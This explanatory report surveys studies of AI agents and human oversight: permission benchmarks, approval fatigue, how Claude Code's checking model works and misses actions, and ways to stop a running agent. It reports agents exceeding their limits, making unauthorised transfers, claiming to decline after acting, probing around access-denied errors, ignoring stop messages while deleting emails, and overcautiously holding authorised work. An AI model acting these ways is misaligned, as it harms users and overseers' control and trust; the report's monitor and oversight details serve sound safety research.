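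Astra did better than Sol when OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). A simulator produced the tool replies, so nothing real was at risk.

Long sessions may make it harder for an agent to keep track of what each approval covers. OpenAI tested this with dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle many tasks in succession. Each test had a first task, several related tasks and a final one, and the limits on what the agent could do often changed without the user saying so. The agent exceeded its limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in the middle and in 19.7% with ten. The violations were moderately severe, such as an unrequested edit to a shared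 document. In a separate test, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where a permission explicitly changed partway through a task.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to act and when to hold back by giving each agent pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, one detail differs, so the agent should decline or ask. For example, two documents might disagree about which version of a policy is current, or a tool for checking payments might be missing.

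An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that decides at random would score at most 25% on average. The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs in simulated workplaces. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The models averaged 45.7%.

Most models acted too often. On average, they handled 80.6% of the "act" versions correctly but only 59.1% of the "decline or ask" versions. Only Opus 4.7 did better at declining than at acting. Models were best at detecting that a necessary tool was missing and worst at detecting conflicting evidence. They declined about equally often whether the task would change something or only produce a report.

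The order of steps also mattered. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required check was unavailable, then made unauthorised $500 transfers anyway. Liu and colleagues use the term "post-hoc abstention" for cases where an agent carries out an action and then tells the user it declined. This happened in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have declined, but in about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that change something. It is especially harmful because the user has no reason to look for damage.

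The scores somewhat overstate how dangerous the agents were, because the researchers counted a run as a failure if the agent took no harmful action but didn't clearly decline or ask. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agents should have declined. The tasks are also machine-generated, and each model tried each one only once. Three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs rated at least 94% of them as well designed.

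In the case of the cancelled flight, the agent could avoid the problem without asking the customer anything if it did the steps in a better order. It could read the whole request, check that a suitable seat exists, and only then cancel. If it found a contradiction or no suitable seat, it could ask while the customer still had a ticket.

### Asking too often

Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found nearly the opposite problem in *SteerBench-Work*. They gave models written descriptions of the moment just before an action, including the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence. The model had to allow the action or hold it for a person, and asking a question counted as holding. Many of the 106 scenarios were based on public incidents. The correct answer was to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold in 50.

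The researchers tested 30 combinations of models and reasoning settings and took the majority answer from five attempts at each scenario. The models wrongly held authorised work in 471 of 1,677 cases (28.1%) and wrongly allowed unsafe work in 15 of 1,500 (1.0%).

Many of the errors came from situations that resembled a well-known scandal. One scenario is based on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued unlawful welfare debts. An agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices, although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the action. In the reversed version, an agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and the fairness of the process. 24 of the 30 combinations wrongly held this action too. Across all such scenarios, the models judged 98.5% of the original incidents correctly, but only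 63.8% of the reversed versions.

These rates depend on judgements about the right answer. When Serdar and Mertayak used the majority answer of three human raters instead of their own, wrongful holds rose to 41.1% and wrongful approvals fell to 0.36%. The difference between the original incidents and the reversed versions also shrank to about four points. The safe scenarios may have been harder, since nobody matched them for difficulty. The direction of the error was the same under both sets of answers, but its size is uncertain.

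The two benchmarks' results differ partly because a model can be too cautious when it only has to judge an action, yet not cautious enough when it is trying to finish a task. SteerBench-Work tests the first situation and gives the model all the evidence. In AgentAbstain, the model has to notice the problem while working on the task.

Reducing one error usually increases the other. An agent that asks whenever it has a slight doubt will miss few dangerous actions but ask many needless questions. Suppose a share *u* of proposed actions is unsafe, the agent fails to ask about a share *m* of the unsafe ones, and it asks needlessly about a share *f* of the safe ones. With *L* and *c* again standing for the costs of a mistake and a question, and a reviewer who always answers correctly, the average cost per action is approximately

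*u* · *m* · *L* + (1 − *u*) · *f* · *c*

This leaves out the small cost of the justified questions. In this example, one action in a thousand is unsafe and each question costs $5. A strict agent has SteerBench-Work's average error rates, *m* = 1% and *f* = 28.1%, while a more relaxed agent has *m* = 10% and *f* = 5%.

| Loss from one missed action | Strict agent | Relaxed agent |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.60 per action | $2.25 per action |
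| $2,000 | $1.42 per action | $0.45 per action |

The strict agent is cheaper when a mistake costs $20,000, and the relaxed agent is cheaper when a mistake costs $2,000, so one setting won't suit every tool. The strict agent would ask roughly 282 questions per thousand actions, only one of them about an unsafe action. If people start approving actions without reading the questions, which the next section examines, the strict agent loses much of its advantage.

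Better judgement can reduce both wrongly held safe actions and wrongly allowed unsafe ones. In SteerBench-Work, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning held 8 of the 56 safe actions and allowed none of the 50 unsafe ones. Although it is a small model, this was the highest average accuracy of any combination of model and reasoning effort. With high reasoning effort, the same model held 17 safe actions, so more reasoning does not necessarily improve decisions. Fifty unsafe actions are too few to show that the model never misses one, since a model that misses 5% of them would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time.

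### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Models often recognise a danger in general but ignore it during a task. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this with 328 recorded episodes in which an agent using emulated tools had done something risky. They turned each episode into three tests:

1. **Knowing the risk.** The model reads a short general description, such as an agent deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they matter, and says whether it is risky. Models passed more than 98% of the time.
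2. **Recognising it in a concrete case.** The model reads the actual record of instructions, tool calls and replies, and answers the same question. Pass rates ranged from 60.3% to 88.4%.
3. **Avoiding it in action.** The model takes over the task just before the risky step and decides what to do next. Pass rates ranged from 4.8% to 25.6%.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every episode was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would get a perfect score on the first two tests. The third test started at points where earlier agents had gone wrong, and only the highest safety rating counted as a pass. When Tang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the third test rose from 18.3% to 55.2%, so the original prompt evidently hadn't drawn out all of the model's knowledge. The same instructions raised Llama 3.1 70B's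 pass rate much less, from 4.9% to 16.5%.

The models in that study are now old, and no newer benchmark repeats its three tests, so it's unclear exactly how much the gap has changed. It has probably narrowed in the best models. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether an agent respects a warning or an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI created the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it. Most of the situations in the test were low-stakes, however.

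In some AgentAbstain tasks, the problem appeared only while the agent was working, for example in a tool's reply. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent saw the warning sign and continued anyway.

Newer models still make this mistake. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 110 ordinary office requests, each with a hidden way to cause harm. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting to put an employee on a formal improvement plan, and the agent should keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Stopping to ask counted as safe unless the agent had already done something harmful.

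Each model tried every task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. The researchers had selected tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed, so these rates don't apply to typical office work.

Astra failed 30 tasks at least once. In 15 of them, it found the relevant restriction and then broke it. In another six, it treated an existing approval as covering something else, much as Sol did with the virtual machines. It failed to find the decisive evidence in only one. Li and colleagues attributed 41% to 44% of the other three models' failed tasks to restrictions that the model had found but not applied.

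The agent already had the information in those failures, so better searching would not have prevented them. A harness could enforce some of the restrictions, for instance by blocking the deletion of files that a company has marked for retention. The failure involving the improvement plan would be much harder for a harness to prevent, because the calendar entry is permitted and the harm comes from a few words in its title.

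## Whether the reviewer catches a dangerous request

A confirmation request prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent runs. People who answer many such requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some companies now have a checking model answer most requests instead.

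### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with a checking model on the same dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

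The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's checking model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Some features of the design probably lowered the testers' score. They were working on an unfamiliar project, and someone who doesn't know which database is live can't recognise that a command would delete it. They also had no data of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which made it easy to miss, though dangerous commands are usually just as rare in practice.

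Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. It gives no false-block rate for either reviewer in this experiment, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The decline over a session may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and if testers who clicked through prompts quickly tended to see the command later, the late group would contain more careless testers.

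These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%.

People did much better in a shorter experiment with plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

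These participants read everyday descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of their requests were out of bounds, so they had good reason to stay alert. Some of their approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't include but few users would mind. Catch rates depend heavily on such conditions, so neither 13.6% nor 59.6% applies to human review in general.

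### What a second reviewer adds

A company could keep both reviewers and let an action run only if the person and the checking model both allow it. Anthropic reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected six that the model allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
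| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

At least one of the two reviewers, a person and a model, stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That rate would have been 0.6 percentage points lower with the model alone and 76 points lower with the person alone.

That is less than the separate catch rates suggest. If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, they would both miss a command with probability 0.110 × 0.864, or 9.5%, which is about 100 commands. They actually both missed 110. The general rule is

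P(both miss) = P(model misses) · P(person misses | model misses)

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, perhaps because some commands look harmless to any reviewer. The value of a second check therefore depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches. A person who caught half of the model's 116 misses would have raised the combined share caught to 94.5%.

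How a company combines the person's answer with the model's matters even more. If the person can overrule the model, an action stops only when both object. If the testers had given the same answers under this arrangement, it would have stopped 137 commands (13.0%), slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone.

People would probably take more care if a model passed them only a few requests, but Yan's experiment suggests that they would still often approve ones that exceed the task. In one group, a model first allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the task. The participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. They saw the same neutral descriptions as everyone else, and an explanation of the risk might have helped.

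Claude Code doesn't let users overrule auto mode on one kind of action. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking a button.

### Approval in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes work before starting it. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The rejected plans suggest that people engage with some requests, although a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design.

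Many people skip some or all of the permission prompts, and human review can't catch a dangerous request that nobody sees. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users turn it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

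Developers describe the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 recruited more widely. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described giving up on reading anything when a deadline was three hours away.

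These answers are self-reported, and people may overestimate how carefully they read. The answers still suggest that attention varies with the request. About three quarters said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

Anthropic also compared actual harm in manually approved and auto mode sessions. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among these sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

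This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions differently in the two modes, which would skew the result. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary sessions go wrong, since the sample included only flagged sessions.

### How the checking model works

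Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Fixed rules allow calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file.
2. Calls with more potential for harm go to the checking model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's commentary and the tools' replies.
3. In the first stage, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs.
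4. If it flags the call, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The checking model doesn't see the agent's commentary, so the agent can't mislead it with a persuasive but wrong explanation, such as a claim that the user has already agreed. It doesn't see the tools' output either, which protects it from instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or file. Anthropic found that the model did worse on real cases of overreach when it received this material. But leaving it out also deprives the model of some useful facts. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

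The model has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project), and the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It should also block an agent from searching for other access tokens after a login error, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

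The second stage reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the model on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the acceptable calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the acceptable calls and missed 17% of the overreaching actions.

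A checker that blocks too much can also make a session less safe, because after 20 blocks the user has to approve actions again. Harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 calls at a false-block rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 calls at 0.4%.

### Why the miss rate depends on the test

Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%. The tests used very different dangerous actions, and Anthropic changed the checking model between some of the tests.

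The lowest miss rates come from synthetic attacks. In Anthropic's first report, the model missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the model, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. The model caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be slightly too low because Anthropic had used some of these attacks to strengthen the model.

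In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used deliberately ambiguous tasks that involved running software and servers. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open which systems the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The 128 tasks led to 253 state-changing actions.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first report | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
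| Apollo Research, after changes to the model | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, first report | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Overreach in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The last figure covers the whole permission system. Of the 160 actions that the checking model itself evaluated, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task and do not see the results as contradictory. Their study dates from April 2026, before several improvements to auto mode, so the current version may do better.

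Ambiguous cases are difficult for the checking model because it has to infer what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its first report, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This problem doesn't arise with commands that are dangerous whatever the user meant.

An operator's own miss rate therefore depends on which dangerous actions its agents attempt:

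*m* = Σ *w*ₖ · *m*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the share of dangerous actions that are of kind *k*, and *m*ₖ is the miss rate for that kind. Suppose the model misses 11% of clear dangers and 70% of ambiguous ones. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, it misses about 17% overall, and if half are, it misses about 41%. The two rates come from different tests and versions, so this is only an illustration. But no single published miss rate can apply to every operator, because the overall rate depends on each operator's mix of dangerous actions.

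A better checking model may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can resolve some ambiguities, because the deciding fact, such as which server the user had in mind, appears nowhere in the conversation. The model could treat every unclear case as forbidden, but would then block more acceptable work. The user knows the answer, so unclear permission is a good reason to interrupt them. Clear dangers are probably a weaker reason, because the model caught most of them in the tester study.

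Anthropic also cites a test of attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no permission checks, so the checking model could have prevented very few. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a checking model can contribute, because OpenAI's version reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

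Many users now have a model check their agent's actions by default. Auto mode, which uses such a model, was the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan by 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its first report, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

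### Requests that people can judge

A reviewer can't make a good decision if the request leaves out important facts. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. At PocketOS, the request identified the volume only by a code. It would have been much harder to approve by mistake if it had read "Delete the live bookings database; your newest other copy is three months old." To write this, the harness would have had to look up what the volume contained and when it was last copied.

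Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether the user can undo the action and how, with a stronger warning when they can't. Their survey partly supports this, since people say they already take more care over deletions. But the label has to be right, because a careful person who is wrongly told that a backup exists will be less cautious.

The reviewer may also need to know about earlier steps. An agent might be allowed to export a customer list and to email a contractor, but not to send the contractor the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an interface that links each request to the relevant earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. An ordinary log contains the same facts, but the reviewer has to connect them.

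Describing an agent's actions in plain language is not enough by itself to make reviewers catch the dangerous ones. Everyone in Yan's study read everyday descriptions, but people who had to approve or reject every action still approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. About a third of these people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that the task had not mentioned.

The answers a reviewer can give also matter. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users reject either one action or a whole approach, so that "don't read my password file" would be a different answer from "don't do anything that needs my password".

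### Approving plans and setting rules

When users approve a plan, they make one larger decision instead of many small ones, at a stage when people seem more willing to say no. The 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because nobody planted any in the plans to see whether users noticed them.

A plan is also only the agent's forecast of its own actions. The PocketOS agent decided to delete the volume after it ran into a credential problem, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. A harness can make that assumption safer by comparing each action with the approved plan and asking for approval again when the agent departs from it.

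People can also set standing rules in advance. Yan tested this with a third group of 35 participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they blocked only 39.6% of the overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action.

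The main reason is that people in this group rarely made a firm decision in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions when the requests came. Their few "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered. It isn't clear why this group approved so much more than the others. Some of its members were recruited later and not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the start. Still, the experiment suggests that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and that fewer requests do not automatically make people more careful with each one.

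### How often to ask

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires, to find out when further questions do more harm than good. The reviewer answers the first *C* requests perfectly and then gets worse:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous one. With *C* = 25, that chance is 100% up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

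If the system sends too few actions for review, dangerous ones run unreviewed, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves the dangerous ones anyway. Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled agent actions that a language model had scored for risk.

| Requests before fatigue (*C*) | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
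|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The model also gives a rule for deciding whether to send the reviewer one more request. While the reviewer is tiring, each extra request lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous request by 0.02. If the system expects to send *k* more dangerous requests, the extra one reduces the expected number of later catches by 0.02*k*. It adds *p* · *r* expected catches, where *p* is the chance that the current action is dangerous and *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is. At the 45th request, *r* is 0.6, so with ten dangerous requests still to come, asking is worthwhile only if *p* is above one third.

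Turan says that this is a modelling result and that the shape of the curve follows from the assumed fatigue. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than in ordinary work, so the best shares in the table are not targets for a real system. Besides taking a minute, a question can use up attention that the reviewer may need for a later one.

The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous request. In Anthropic's study, people caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If that figure carried over to a real workplace, sending reviewers fewer requests could prevent the fall to 5%, but it could not raise the rate much above 17%. Requests therefore need to be both fewer and easier to judge.

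### Watching the agent work

In some systems, a person watches the agent continuously instead of answering separate requests. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns, designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, doing eight others. They could pause the recording or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with what the agent did.

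Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show an improvement in only ten. In four tasks, everybody avoided the trick, whether supervising or working alone, and in the other two, supervisors did worse than people working alone. The largest gain was for pre-selected settings, where 80.0% of supervisors avoided the trick, compared with 33.3% of people working alone.

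Because the comparison is between people supervising an agent and people doing the task themselves, it does not show how much the supervisors improved on the agent's own performance. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator stopped to ask before creating an account. But when a site demanded unnecessary registration, only 25% of the supervisors avoided it, compared with 40% of the people working alone.

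Supervisors often escaped a trick without noticing it. They stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Many looked only at what the agent had selected, and one said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons.

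The study is small, with about 11 people per task in each condition, and the recordings lasted minutes. Someone watching an agent for hours would probably do worse. Even so, the results support showing a supervisor the alternatives the agent passed over as well as the option it chose.

### Attention and skill over time

Long-term use of agents may weaken reviewers in a way that a better prompt can't fix. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand their work to agents get less practice at it, and so become less able to recognise an agent's mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. A database administrator who has not restored a backup by hand for two years may not notice that an agent's command will overwrite the backup.

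The paper's proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and sharing the oversight of long or high-stakes tasks among several people. Reviewers could also rotate between different tasks, or alternate between doing the same task with and without AI. The paper also suggests reviewing related changes together and making sure that the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it quickly. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation. The paper argues for trying them with agents but contains no trial showing that they help people catch dangerous requests.

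In a planted test, the harness occasionally shows a reviewer a fake dangerous request and carries out nothing, whatever the reviewer answers. This applies the method of Anthropic's study to people doing their normal work. Planted tests measure how often reviewers miss dangerous requests, and may also help them miss fewer. A reviewer who misses a planted request can take a break or hand over to someone else.

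The results would also give an estimate of *d*, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, which is needed to decide whether asking is worth its cost. Suppose a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted requests, so *d* is about 15%. Asking about the earlier unrecoverable deletion, with an expected loss of $100, would save about $15, which is more than the $5 cost of the question. Asking about the recoverable deletion, with an expected loss of $1, would save only about 15 cents, so it would not be worth $5. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, and a company would need to repeat them at different points in a shift to detect fatigue.

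Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers with planted requests is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people are judged by it. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted requests without getting better at spotting real ones. An employer could reduce both risks by varying the tests and keeping the results out of performance reviews.

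Approvals from tired reviewers can also cause harm later if a company uses them as data. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since people often click "allow" out of habit or lack of time. A harness that learned from those clicks would stop requesting approval for actions that users had been approving without reading. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar risk in training, where rewarding an agent for approvals could teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

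## Stopping an agent that is already running

If a reviewer approves a dangerous request, or the harness runs it without requiring approval, a person can still limit the damage by stopping the agent. This works only if the stop reaches, in time, the program causing the harm.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her emails, but it continued. The agent was OpenClaw, which people can run on their own computers. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction to wait.

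Yue's screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

A Meta AI director whose OpenClaw agent was deleting her emails couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it, according to her post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*. The deletions ended only when she killed every process on that machine, according to a message she sent the agent, shown in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though an AI system wrote that summary.

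A typed message can stop an agent only if the model reads and follows it. The message may wait in a queue while a command runs, and the model can fail to follow it even after reading it. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on how the model responded.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The methods below are ordered from weakest to strongest. A method is stronger the less it relies on the agent and its harness. Sub-agents are agents that the first agent starts.

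| Method | What enforces it | What can keep running | What it can leave half done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the chat | The model | Everything, until the model reads the message and complies | The task, at whatever point the model stops |
| Interrupt | The harness | Background commands, sub-agents, remote requests | The current command |
| Ending the process | The operating system | Separate programs, scheduled jobs, remote requests | A file the program was writing |
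| Revoking credentials | The service that accepts them | Local programs, jobs the service has already accepted | A series of linked requests |
| Cutting the network | A firewall or cloud provider | Local programs, jobs on remote servers | Uploads, and requests whose replies never arrive |

**Messages.** Some harnesses treat certain messages as commands. In Claude Code, an ordinary reply to a busy background session, such as "please stop", waits in a queue. But a reply that consists of exactly "/stop" ends the session at once, according to Anthropic's *Agent view*, because the harness acts on it directly without going through the model.

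When a user interrupts Claude Code with the Escape key, the agent keeps the work done so far. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists a separate shortcut for ending background sub-agents, which the user has to press twice within three seconds. Codex has a similar division. *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop* describes a change under which an interrupt ends the agent's turn but leaves its background programs running, and "/stop" ends those programs. The interface described in OpenAI's *Codex App Server* reports an interrupted turn as completed, even though programs the agent started may still be running.

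In Claude Code, closing the terminal window doesn't stop a background session, and neither does typing "/exit" while viewing one. Pressing Ctrl+X in the list of sessions stops the selected session, but pressing it again within two seconds deletes the session. This can also delete the separate working copy that Claude Code made for the session, including any uncommitted changes.

Interrupting a command can cause errors if the agent later tries to complete the task. When a user moves a Claude Code session to the background, the harness sometimes stops a running shell command. Anthropic warns that the agent then has no record of having started the command and may run it again. If the command was adding a $10 credit to every customer's account, some customers could receive the credit twice.

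**Ending the process.** The operating system can end the harness even if the harness has frozen. Programs the agent started may keep running, because ending a process does not always end the others it launched. Killing everything, as Yue did, was therefore safer than closing one window. Killing a program also interrupts whatever it is doing, so a file may be left partly written. Databases usually avoid this because they discard any transaction that has not committed when the connection drops. A remote service will normally finish a deletion it has already accepted.

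**Revoking credentials.** Cancelling an access token makes a service refuse further requests from every program that uses it, including sub-agents and forgotten jobs on other machines. The operator has to know which tokens the agent has, which can be difficult if it has picked up a stray one, as at PocketOS. Some services keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, because they check its signature but not a central list. Revoking access halfway through a flight change may leave the customer with no flight.

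**Cutting the network.** A firewall can block all of the agent's traffic without anyone listing its tokens. If the model runs on a remote server, as it does for most commercial agents, the harness also stops receiving tool calls. A script that is already deleting local files will keep running. The connection must be cut at the machine running the agent. If Yue had turned off her phone's connection, OpenClaw would have carried on.

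Each method has a gap, so an operator who doesn't know where the harm is coming from should probably end the processes first, then revoke the credentials, then look for scheduled jobs and unfinished remote requests.

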